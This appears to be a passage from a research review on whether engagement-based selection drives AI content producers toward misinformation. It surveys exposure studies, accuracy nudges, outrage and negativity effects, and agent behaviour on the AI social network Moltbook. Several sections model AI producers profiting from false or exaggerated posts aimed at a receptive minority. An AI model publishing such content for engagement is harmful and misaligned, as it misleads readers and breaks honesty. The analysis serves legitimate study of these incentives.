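
Budak and colleagues conclude that people in this fringe mostly seek out such content themselves, and that recommendation algorithms on average push users toward more moderate material.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier used a simple model to work out what low exposure implies. If a share $c$ of news is misinformation, and people accept a fraction $b_r$ of the reliable news and $b_m$ of the misinformation they see, the quality of the information environment is

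$$S = (1-c)\,b_r - c\,b_m$$

If 5% of news is misinformation ($c = 0.05$), and people accept 60% of reliable news ($b_r = 0.6$) and 30% of misinformation ($b_m = 0.3$), the score is 0.555. It would rise by only 0.015 if nobody believed any misinformation. Raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61.6% would have the same effect, and in Acerbi, Altay and Mercier's simulations an increase of about one percentage point was enough to match it. They conclude that building trust in reliable news deserves more effort than it gets.

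The conclusion depends heavily on $c$. If a quarter of news were misinformation, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by ten points to match the effect of eliminating belief in misinformation. Most of the exposure studies also classify whole websites, which overstates the problem when an unreliable site publishes true stories. But Acerbi, Altay and Mercier note that their estimates leave out individuals' own posts, group chats and memes. AI producers can easily publish in those formats, and a list of untrustworthy websites does not cover an account that posts generated videos.

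### Criticism since 2025

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) judged individual posts instead. A group led by this fact-checking organisation collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Fact-checkers assessed a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views. They found false or misleading claims in about 25% of the sampled posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

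These percentages cover only posts about the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, not whole feeds. The group found the posts by searching, and half of its search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". If such posts made up a tenth of what people watch on TikTok and everything else were harmless, the 25% would amount to 2.5% of the feed, which is close to the older estimates. Both sides can therefore be right about prevalence, because one measures falsehood across people's whole media diet and the other measures it in what they see on a contested subject. The second figure is more relevant to AI producers who specialise in health advice or migration.

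Definitions differ as well. In Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024), the psychologist Sander van der Linden estimated that perhaps 20 or 30% of what people see in their feeds is misleading health information. *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025) argues that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it affects important beliefs and behaviour.

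Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, replied that people accept falsehoods because of deeper problems such as polarisation and mistrust, which also cause the behaviour that others blame on misinformation. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answered that the influence runs both ways, since misinformation can worsen mistrust, which then makes people more receptive to it. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation as strategy*, added that some misinformation aims to wear down shared standards of truth more than to persuade anyone of a particular claim.

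This dispute matters because the argument about supply rests on the assumption that supply doesn't change demand. If exposure creates new demand, content that is cheap to produce can enlarge its own market. In the models of Wei and colleagues, users' tastes drift toward whatever the system produces, which shows how such a loop could become entrenched. But there is little evidence that this effect is large. Simon and Altay cite a field experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable American voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

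### Attention, habit, partisanship and age

People may share false stories because they aren't thinking about accuracy. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues tested this with accuracy prompts, brief reminders that typically ask a person to judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate. Participants then say how likely they would be to share each of several true and false headlines. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains that a reminder should make no difference to people who already know a story is false and want to share it anyway.

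In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 of their group's experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to share false headlines was 0.341 without an accuracy prompt and 0.309 with one. For true headlines, the average was 0.396 without a prompt and 0.404 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between true and false headlines grew by about 72%, a large percentage mainly because the original gap was so small.

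Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated one of these experiments, on headlines about COVID-19. They found no effect among the first 701 participants. After recruiting 882 more, as their plan required, they found an effect about half the size of the original. Prompts probably help, but less than the first reports suggested.

Even a small effect could matter if it lasted. Suppose the number of copies each post gets is proportional to Pennycook and Rand's averages. A false headline would then get 14% fewer copies than a true one without a prompt and 24% fewer with one. If half the headlines were false at the start, false ones would fall to a tenth of the total in about 15 rounds of copying without prompts and about eight with them. But on a real platform, the false headlines in circulation are the ones that already did well,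 and stated intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of false claims about vaccines and infertility in sub-Saharan Africa, 52.1% of respondents said they would share a misleading article on Facebook, but only 13.8% did so when they had the chance moments later.

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, attribute the sharing of false news more to habit than to inattention. Platforms reward sharing with likes and comments, so frequent users learn to share whatever usually gets those rewards, and eventually do so without considering the consequences. In the paper's experiments, the participants with the strongest sharing habits shared a disproportionate amount of the false news. They also shared stories that went against their own politics, which partisanship would not explain.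 An audience of habitual sharers gives producers little reason to be accurate, even if every member could spot a false headline when asked.

Partisanship still affects what people look for and believe. The last row of the table above implies that the most conservative fifth of Americans made more than six times as many visits per person to untrustworthy sites as everyone else. Simon and Altay describe an experiment in which repeating false statements by Donald Trump increased belief in them among Republicans and decreased it among Democrats. A producer who serves one party can therefore keep the trust of that party's readers while the other party's readers dismiss it. Pennycook and Rand found no robust difference in how well prompts worked for liberals and conservatives, so partisans may respond to them no less than other people do.

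The evidence on age is mixed. Older respondents in the African study were more willing to share the false article, but accuracy prompts had a larger effect on older participants in Pennycook and Rand's experiments. This suggests that some older people share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy, and would stop if reminded to consider it.

### The paradox of virality

People also share things they don't like or believe. In *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel (2025) reviewed research on why information spreads and concluded that widely shared content is often not widely liked. They call this the "paradox of virality" and reject the idea that what people share reveals what they prefer.

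People share claims for reasons other than believing them. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, lists evidence that people knowingly pass on falsehoods to gain social rewards, or because they find them interesting or entertaining. *No one is immune to misinformation* reports a survey of subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter, who were very concerned about misinformation, yet 24% were willing to share something that might be false. Asked why they had shared claims they were unsure about, 38% said they wanted a second opinion and 37% said the claim seemed interesting. A platform can't tell from share counts which shares were endorsements and which were requests for a second opinion.

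Public engagement also differs from private reading. Budak and colleagues cite a study of links on Facebook in the United States. Among links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0% of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in representative data. An estimate based on widely shared links would therefore overstate the audience's appetite for fake news almost threefold.

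Selecting for engagement involves the same mistake. Ferbach and colleagues prove that retraining raises the average reward, where the reward is whatever makes users pick one output over another. If a company trains its model on what people share, the model may learn to produce stories that annoy most of the people who see them. AI producers could therefore converge on content their audience dislikes, even if nobody is gullible. This weakens the common defence that engagement metrics give people what they want, as well as the first view's inference that the public prefers falsehoods because they are popular.

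### How people react to content they think is AI-made

If audiences recognised and distrusted AI content, AI producers would have to earn engagement by some means other than imitating people. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) studied reactions on a test platform they had built. They put 680 American participants into groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI tools, and the others each had one of four: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

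All four tools made comments longer. The chat assistant, for example, raised the average from 19 to 29 words. Participants who had the chat assistant or the suggested replies also said that AI would make them more willing to join online discussions. But people in the groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters rated other participants' comments as less informative and lower in quality than people in the groups without AI did. "Dislike" reactions increased with every tool. These discussions could still have scored well on a ranking metric that added up comments, words and reactions of all kinds.

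Participants with AI tools were also more suspicious of each other. In groups without tools, participants believed that 13.8% of the others were using AI, compared with between 37.7% and 43.6% in groups with tools. Anyone with a tool on their own screen could guess that others had one too, so this rise does not show that people could detect AI writing. Their estimates were also too low. In the chat groups, participants suspected only 39% of the others, but 94% had used the assistant at least once. Only 13 to 16% of final comments directly overlapped with the assistant's text, so most participants had used it for ideas or information, which is hard for a reader to notice.

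Suspicion does not necessarily protect readers from a false claim, either. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Warning readers about AI sources lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's specific claims worked much better, and combining the correction with the warning removed the influence.

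General suspicion can also hurt accurate producers. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to doubt true news too much. If readers trust AI content less regardless of its accuracy, an AI producer that checks its facts loses as much as one that invents them, so the suspicion doesn't change which of the two competition favors.

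### A small audience can be enough

Even if audiences prefer accuracy on average, accurate producers may not win, because some people engage much more than others. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* cites a finding that 0.1% of Twitter users shared about 80% of the misinformation around the 2016 US election. Budak and colleagues find this concentration reassuring about the typical user, but it also gives a few users great influence over engagement figures.

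Suppose that 95% of users like 2 in 100 accurate posts and 1 in 100 false ones, while the other 5% like 5 in 100 accurate posts and 40 in 100 false ones. If 100 typical users see each post, an accurate post gets 2.15 likes on average and a false one gets 2.95, or 37% more. Producers who copy what earns the most likes will then copy false posts, even though 95% of users prefer accurate ones.

Cheap production also lets producers profit from the minority alone, as the specialised producers do in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. If 10,000 people wanted false stories about vaccines, and each was worth a tenth of a cent in advertising for every post they read, a post that reached all of them would earn $10. That wouldn't cover a writer who charges $50, but it would cover a model's cost of one cent. If more producers split the same readers, up to 1,000 posts could share the $10 before the next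 one lost money.

The 10,000 readers still have limited time, so Simon, Altay and Mercier may be right that AI adds little to the amount of misinformation people read, even if the number of false posts grows a thousandfold. Their argument is about what people read, but the question of what AI producers converge on also concerns what they publish. Unread posts matter less to the public, but a company that gathers training data from the web without regard to readership will still collect them.

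The few who spread falsehood sometimes reach people outside their own group. In *The voice of few, the opinions of many*, Castioni, Andrighetto and colleagues (2022) studied unreliable content about COVID-19 on Twitter and found a small group of active "creators" and a majority of "consumers". A minority with strong tastes can therefore keep a producer in business until one of the producer's stories reaches a wider public.

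### What would make accuracy pay

Accuracy pays when readers can discover an invention, remember who published it and withhold engagement afterwards. The loss $L$ in the earlier inequality then equals $hT$, measured in posts, where $h$ is the share of informed readers who hold the invention against its source and $T$ is the number of later posts they ignore. With $q$ as the share of readers who learn the truth and $g$ as the gain on one post, an invention costs the producer more than it gains when

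$$q\,h\,T > g$$

Suppose a falsehood raises a post's engagement by 5%, 2% of readers learn the truth, and a quarter of those remember the source and ignore its next 20 posts. The loss is $0.02 \times 0.25 \times 20$, or 10% of one post's engagement, so the operator gets more engagement by being honest. If the operator abandons the account after five more posts, the loss falls to 2.5%, and the falsehood brings more engagement. Because the three factors multiply, the loss is zero if no readers remember the source, however many learn the truth.

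AI may make checking easier. In Møller and colleagues' discussion of oats, 40% of participants' messages to the chat assistant were attempts to check facts. But corrections must also reach the people who saw the original claim. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found in *Inattention and Differential Exposure* that media reports questioning false claims of election fraud often failed to reach the American public, even though few people had one-sided news diets. Corrections attached to the post, such as Community Notes on X, might reach more of the people who saw the claim.

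Memory can help false claims spread. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* found that people judge claims they have seen before as more accurate and are therefore more likely to share them. A producer who invents a claim benefits when readers remember it but forget its source. According to research that Simon and Altay cite, the effect disappears when people distrust the source, so familiar names and stable accounts are important.

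Audiences as a whole show little sign of abandoning unreliable accounts. On most platforms, Science Feedback found no significant difference in follower growth between accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation and credible ones. On X, the unreliable accounts grew about 3.5 times as fast. Some followers may leave in disappointment, but if new ones outnumber them, the producer has no reason to change.

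A newspaper with a reputation can benefit from the same conditions. In an experiment reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) showed some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. These readers' trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche* itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, yet their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5%. After five months, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher, which cut the rate of cancellations by about a third. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a trustworthy source becomes more valuable as misinformation becomes more common. An AI producer with a new account would first have to build the reputation that the *Süddeutsche* already had with these readers.

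## Whether engagement rewards falsehood or the traits that accompany it

According to the first view, false posts draw more engagement than accurate ones, while according to the fourth, readers punish falsehood when they notice it. Both could be wrong if audiences respond to how novel, negative or infuriating a post is and hardly care whether it is true. The disagreement is about $b_a$, the effect of accuracy on a post's success when its other traits stay the same. Most of the evidence comes from posts that people wrote, often before generative AI was common, but AI producers now compete for much the same audience.

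### False news on Twitter

The best-known evidence that falsehood spreads better comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They took rumours that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed and traced their spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. About 3 million people took part in some 126,000 cascades, each made up of an original tweet and the chain of retweets that followed from it.

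False stories spread faster and reached more people than true ones. The top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. People who spread falsehoods tended to have fewer followers, so popular accounts do not explain the difference. After adjusting for such differences between accounts, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. The pattern remained when they removed bots.

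If engagement selection turned retweets directly into copies, false posts with an advantage of that size would grow from 10% to half of the total in a little over four rounds, compared with 45 rounds for the 5% advantage in the earlier worked example.

The sample is unusual, though. Fact-checkers rarely investigate a routine report that nobody doubts, so the "true" stories were mostly ones that somebody had doubted. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) reports 82,605 false cascades and only 24,409 true ones in the same data, a much higher share of falsehood than in ordinary news. Vosoughi and colleagues tried to address this by having three students judge 13,240 other cascades, about rumours that the fact-checkers had not covered. False stories spread further there too, which makes the result harder to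 dismiss, but an algorithm had picked out these rumours, so they were not a random selection of news either.

In an older study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, by contrast, Friggeri and colleagues found that true rumours received more shares each than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues, who cite the study, object that its sample was smaller than theirs, that it missed the rise of false news after 2013, and that more shares need not mean deeper or faster spread. For a producer paid by engagement, however, the number of shares matters more than how deeply or quickly a rumour spreads.

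Counting by cascade may also understate how far true stories travel, because each person who posts a story independently starts a new cascade. In the Twitter data, true rumours were more likely than false ones to have more than 1,000 cascades. True stories may therefore spread through more but smaller cascades than false ones. Independent posts matter more than retweets for selection among AI producers, because they are closer to copies.

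### Cascades of equal size

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the Twitter cascades. Large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever they are about, so they compared true and false cascades of the same size. Almost all the structural differences between them disappeared.

True and false stories still differ in how far they spread, with false stories more likely to reach 100 people, as Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*. Juul and Ugander's results fit a simple account in which true and false news spread by similar mechanisms but differ in infectiousness, roughly how readily one person's share leads to others.

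A branching model with invented numbers shows how one such difference can produce the rest. Suppose each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false story leads to 0.85, which is 70% more. The average cascade then contains $1/(1-0.5) = 2$ people for the true story and $1/(1-0.85) \approx 6.7$ for the false one. In the tenth generation of sharing, the expected number of people is $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ for the true story and $0.85^{10} \approx 0.2$ for the false one, a difference of about 200-fold.

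False stories do not seem to spread in a special way, but they still had an advantage in this sample. Vosoughi and colleagues suggested novelty as the explanation. They compared the rumours that a sample of users retweeted with the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true rumours did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust. But the 70% estimate adjusts only for who posted a story, not for its novelty or tone, so it combines any reward for falsehood with the rewards for whatever else was more common in false stories.

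Negativity explains the gap less well than one might expect, because the false rumours that spread furthest drew replies with more positive language. Pröllochs and colleagues measured emotional words in the replies to the same cascades. They found more negative language around false rumours than around true ones, but an increase of one standard deviation in positive language went with 61% larger cascades for false rumours than for true ones.

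### Emotional and moral wording

Other researchers have studied tone regardless of whether the content is true. Berger and Milkman's 2012 work linked sharing to emotional arousal. Suzuki and Inaba (2025), in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing*, summarise the usual finding that people are more likely to share content that evokes awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely to share content that makes them sad. Awe is usually pleasant and anger is not, so arousal may matter more than whether the feeling is pleasant.

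In politics, hostility towards an out-group is especially effective at generating engagement, according to 2021 work by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden cited in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models but leave racial disparities intact* (2026).

The longest dispute concerns words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, counted such words in 313,002 tweets on three political topics and found that each additional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced this result from the original data and applied the method to six other collections of tweets. They also counted the letters X, Y and Z, which have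 no plausible effect on sharing. The table gives the change in spread for each additional word or letter, with controls including the author's number of followers and whether the tweet had links or images.

| Topic | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word, no controls | Per moral-emotional word, with controls | Per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage (original data) | 29,060 | +8%, not significant | +17% | Not tested |
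| Gun control (original data) | 48,394 | +36% | +19% | Not tested |
| Climate change (original data) | 235,548 | +15% | +24% | Not tested |
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +1%, not significant | +8% |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | +28% | +27% | +12% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | No increase | Controls incomplete | +13% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No increase | Controls incomplete | +1% |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No increase | Controls incomplete | No increase |
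| Brexit result | 5,660 | No increase | Controls incomplete | No increase |

Moral-emotional words predicted wider spread in two of the six new collections of tweets, and meaningless letters did in four. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, so the letters may predict spread only because they correlate with length or with something else that helps a tweet spread, and the same could be true of moral-emotional words.

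Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages. Each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more shares. When they pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, the figure was 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The association seems real on average, though smaller than first estimated. But nobody assigned the words to messages at random, so the new figures don't rule out the objection behind the X, Y and Z test, that people may use moral language about events others would have shared anyway.

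### Different headlines for one story

Headline tests come closer to isolating the effect of wording. Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, used to write several headlines for an article and show each visitor one at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%.

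All the headlines in each test led to the same article, so differences in accuracy between articles can't explain why gloomier headlines got more clicks. A producer can evidently gain clicks by choosing gloomier words without inventing anything, although a gloomy headline can itself mislead.

The effect is small compared with other differences between headlines. One test offered four headlines for an item about a little girl and five cartoons. All four contained a negative word, but the best drew clicks from 1.10% of viewers and the worst from 0.66%. The tests also randomised whole headlines, not single words, and an editor who adds a negative word probably changes other things too. Tastes may also shift. The archive covers January 2013 to April 2015, according to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, and even within that period later stories drew fewer clicks than early ones. Robertson and colleagues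 suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers.

### Retelling compared with sharing

People can pass on a story by retelling it or by pressing a share button. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) tested whether the same details help a story spread in both ways. He wrote three short stories, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one story, a disease broke out in an invented hospital. People could catch it by touching one another in the neutral version, and from contaminated faeces in the toilets in the disgusting version.

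In the first experiment, 1,080 British participants formed chains of three and retold a story in their own words. In the second, another 1,200 said whether they would share the stories, either anonymously on a large network such as Reddit or with their friends. The table compares each altered version with its neutral counterpart. The percentages are changes in the odds of sharing, calculated from Acerbi's coefficients.

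| Detail added | Retelling | Anonymous sharing | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More of the story survived | +90% | +83% |
| Threat | More of the story survived | +26%, not significant | +18%, not significant |
| Disgust | No clear difference | −31% | −6%, not significant |

Negative content had an advantage in both experiments, threatening content only in retelling, and disgusting content in neither. Both versions of each story were fictional, so a difference in truth can't explain why one did better. This is direct evidence that tone can matter by itself.

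However, each kind of content appeared in only one story, and a different threat or disgusting detail might have done better. The threatening version also drew somewhat more shares in both conditions, so threat may have a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to confirm. Participants only said whether they would share a story, and they said yes less than 30% of the time.

Acerbi suggests that people's preferences for certain content may influence sharing less than retelling, because people can share something without remembering it. In a market of AI producers, models retell much of the content and people choose among the results. ChatGPT kept threats when it summarised stories in the 2023 chains, but an audience would not necessarily reward them. An operator who assumed that memorable content is also shareable could publish more alarming content than readers want.

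### Outrage in true and false headlines

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) varied whether headlines were true and whether they provoked outrage in the same experiment. They define outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong. They chose headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false, and tested beforehand which ones provoked outrage. Then 730 Americans each read 20 headlines and rated how likely they were to share them.

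Outrage raised ratings of willingness to share by 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40), and it helped true and false headlines about equally. Truth had no clear effect on these ratings, although another 745 people who rated the headlines' accuracy could partly tell true from false, whether or not a headline was outrageous.

This is the best support for the idea that engagement rewards a trait that often accompanies falsehood, regardless of accuracy, but its estimates are not very precise. The interval for the effect of truth runs from −0.24 to 0.07, so the real effect could be nearly as large as the effect of outrage. The estimate of whether outrage helps false headlines more than true ones is even less certain, with a margin of ±0.31. The outrageous headlines also reported different events from the calm ones, so people may have wanted to share them because those events were more important.

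McLoughlin and colleagues also examined about a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. On Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were on average 86% higher for links from unreliable sources than for links from reliable ones, and 57% higher when they compared links posted by the same users. Outrage was associated with more sharing for both kinds of source. This association was stronger for unreliable sources in two sets of tweets and for reliable sources in a third. These results fit the explanation that falsehoods spread because of the outrage that accompanies them, but posts that spread widely also get more replies, which makes an angry one more likely.

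Angry replies don't always mean the post was angry. Yu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, scored posts by how often they contained signs of exaggeration, such as loaded language or false urgency. Tweets by BBC News, Reuters and the *Guardian* scored between 0.0 and 0.8, while the replies to them scored between 4.8 and 12.0. Vosoughi et al. and Pröllochs et al. also measured emotion in replies, so their results describe how audiences reacted and may be a poor guide to how a producer should write.

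### Exaggeration without a false claim

Yu and colleagues also looked at posts that get the facts right but overstate their importance. Their example is a commentator who correctly reports that markets fell by 0.3% but calls the drop a catastrophic collapse.

In a study of 3,240 posts from 69 influencers and other accounts on the Chinese platform Weibo, the study's system flagged about 4% of the posts. Flagged posts received about 20% more reposts and 22% more likes than other posts by the same account, after adjusting for length. Because the comparison is within accounts, the difference can't be explained by famous people exaggerating more.

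But Yu and colleagues did not check whether the language was out of proportion to the facts. They found that Chinese words for "historic" often triggered the system on factual news, so some flagged posts may have earned more reposts because the events were important. The analysis was exploratory, and only about 130 posts carried a flag.

If the effect is real, producers can gain from exaggeration even when every claim would pass a fact-check. Whether accuracy falls then depends on whether it means only that individual claims are true or also that readers come away with the right impression. A reader could learn the right percentage and still wrongly believe that the economy has collapsed.

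### How much the accompanying traits can explain

Suppose that truth makes no difference to sharing, but some other trait multiplies a post's shares by $k$. If a fraction $f$ of false posts and a fraction $h$ of true posts have the trait, false posts get

$$\frac{1+f(k-1)}{1+h(k-1)}$$

times as many shares as true ones. If the trait doubles sharing and appears in 80% of false posts and 30% of true ones, the ratio is 1.8/1.3, so false posts have a 38% advantage. The ratio can never exceed $k$, even when every false post has the trait and no true post does. To explain a 70% advantage by itself, a trait must therefore raise sharing by at least 70%.

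Moral wording probably can't explain why false tweets were 70% more likely to be retweeted. If each moral-emotional word raises retweets by 12%, false tweets would need $\ln 1.7/\ln 1.12$, or nearly five, more of these words than true ones on average. Those would be hard to fit into the 140 characters that Twitter allowed for almost the whole period Vosoughi and colleagues studied. If each negative word raised retweets by 2.3%, the same as its effect on clicks at Upworthy, false tweets would need about 23 more negative words than true ones.

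Several traits together could explain more of the gap in sharing between false and true posts than one trait could. Three traits that each raised sharing by 20% would together multiply it by 1.73, but only if all false posts had all three and true posts had none. Novelty could have a larger effect than any single word, but nobody has measured it well enough to say. The unusual sample of rumours may also explain part of the gap, and some of it may come from falsehood itself.

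### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would start with many real events and write four posts about each one: true and calm, true and heated, false and calm, and false and heated. Researchers would check beforehand that the true and false versions seemed equally novel, then show them to readers at random and record what the readers did. With $F = 1$ for false posts and $T = 1$ for heated ones, average engagement is

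$$\beta_0 + \beta_F F + \beta_T T + \beta_{FT}\,FT$$

Here $\beta_F$ is the advantage of falsehood among calm posts, $\beta_T$ is the effect of heat on true posts, and $\beta_{FT}$ measures how much more heat helps false posts than true ones. If $\beta_F$ and $\beta_{FT}$ are both zero, an accurate post does as well as a false one with the same traits.

The hardest part would be matching true and false posts for novelty, because surprising claims are easier to invent than to find. The experiment would also have to be large. If readers share 20% of true posts and 21% of false ones, false posts have a 5% relative advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 26,000 independent responses for each kind of post. McLoughlin and colleagues collected about 14,600 ratings in total, 20 from each person. An experiment of that size can easily miss an advantage of a few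 percent, but selection would magnify that advantage over many rounds.

Suzuki and Inaba's study comes close to this design. It used Japanese posts about conflicts between men and women and between generations, in true and false versions with strong and weak emotional content. But the false posts all suggested that one group was treating another unfairly, and the true posts did not, so any difference between them could be due to the sense of injustice. In earlier work with these posts, Suzuki and Inaba found that strong anger affected people's willingness to share more than authenticity did, which agrees with the American results.

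### Clicks, shares and topics

People can be less willing to share false stories without being less interested in reading them. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants first judged whether news stories were accurate. They were then willing to share 7% of the false stories and 11% of the true ones, but were about equally interested in reading more of either. After learning the correct answer, they opened the link for 7% of false stories and 9% of true ones. Judging accuracy first probably made them more careful than they would be in an ordinary feed. Still, the results suggest that a producer rewarded for clicks may have less reason to be accurate than one rewarded for shares.

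People also sometimes share articles without reading them. McLoughlin and colleagues found that Facebook links with more angry reactions, or more of other emotional reactions, also had more shares from people who had not opened them. A headline can therefore get shares whatever the article contains, and the paradox of virality suggests it can do so even if people don't like it.

Negative news seems to get both more clicks and more shares. Robertson and colleagues found this for clicks, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports it for shares. Likes have been studied less, and the Weibo figure rests on a small number of posts. None of these studies measured watch time, which is often what matters for video, so they are a weak basis for predicting what AI-generated videos will converge on.

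Most of the evidence also concerns news and politics. Politics was the largest category in the Twitter data, with about 45,000 cascades. Falsehood had an advantage in every category, but false political stories reached 20,000 people nearly three times as fast as other false stories reached 10,000. The effect of tone also varies by subject. Pröllochs and colleagues cite research in which positive language helped news spread but negative language helped health content.

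Young people's willingness to share misinformation has been linked to both negative emotions and positive headlines. In *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents*, those who felt fear or anger were more willing to share than those who felt nothing in particular. But the high school students in *Good news or bad news?* preferred to share misinformation with positive headlines. A producer of false miracle cures might therefore get more shares with hopeful headlines than with ones that provoke outrage.

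The traits that accompany falsehood differ between outlets too. *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025) cites evidence that fake news is generally more emotional and angrier than real news. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares misleading claims from social media with those from other outlets, holding topic, language and date constant. The social media claims relied more on emotion and group identity, while those from other outlets more often hid or manipulated information. Rewarding emotion less would therefore curb misleading social media posts more than calm articles that mislead by leaving out important facts.

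## Whether AI producers adapt to engagement at all

Engagement selection works only if success influences what producers publish next, and AI producers may not respond to success this way.

The largest public test is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it browse, post and take other actions without a person approving each one. Moltbook resembles Reddit in that agents post in topic-based communities, comment, and vote posts up or down. An agent's "karma" is a running total of the approval it has received. People can watch, but officially only agents can post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents in the first eight months.

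### How agents take part

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) traces much of what happens on Moltbook to a few instruction files. An agent's owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs the agent on a schedule. On each run, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. Agents did this every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

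An agent would have to look up how its posts did, store the result and consult it later for votes to influence its writing. Until about 1 March, the checklist did not tell agents to check for replies to their own posts. The owner's settings determine whether an agent can store anything. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes one instruction file that forbids an agent from keeping any memory between sessions and another that leaves its memory on.

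### Conflicting findings about feedback

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested directly whether agents move toward what earned them votes. They split each agent's history into blocks of, for example, ten posts and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. A program turned every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar lists. Li and colleagues then averaged the lists for the high-scoring posts ($c_{top}$), the low-scoring posts ($c_{bot}$), the whole block ($c_{now}$) and the next block ($c_{next}$). With $d$ as the distance between two averages, the agent's progress is

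$$\big[d(c_{next},c_{bot})-d(c_{now},c_{bot})\big]-\big[d(c_{next},c_{top})-d(c_{now},c_{top})\big]$$

The first bracket measures movement away from unpopular posts, and the second measures movement away from popular ones. An agent that learned from its votes would have a positive total. The totals centred on zero and looked almost the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the scores. A second test, which compared wording instead of meaning, gave the same result.

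The test is well designed, but upvotes may have varied too little between posts for it to work well. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. In a typical block of ten, the "worst" three would then be an arbitrary pick from about five tied posts. The test would also barely detect an agent that had learned only to write longer posts on the same subjects. Still, the result rules out any large, general shift toward popular subjects.

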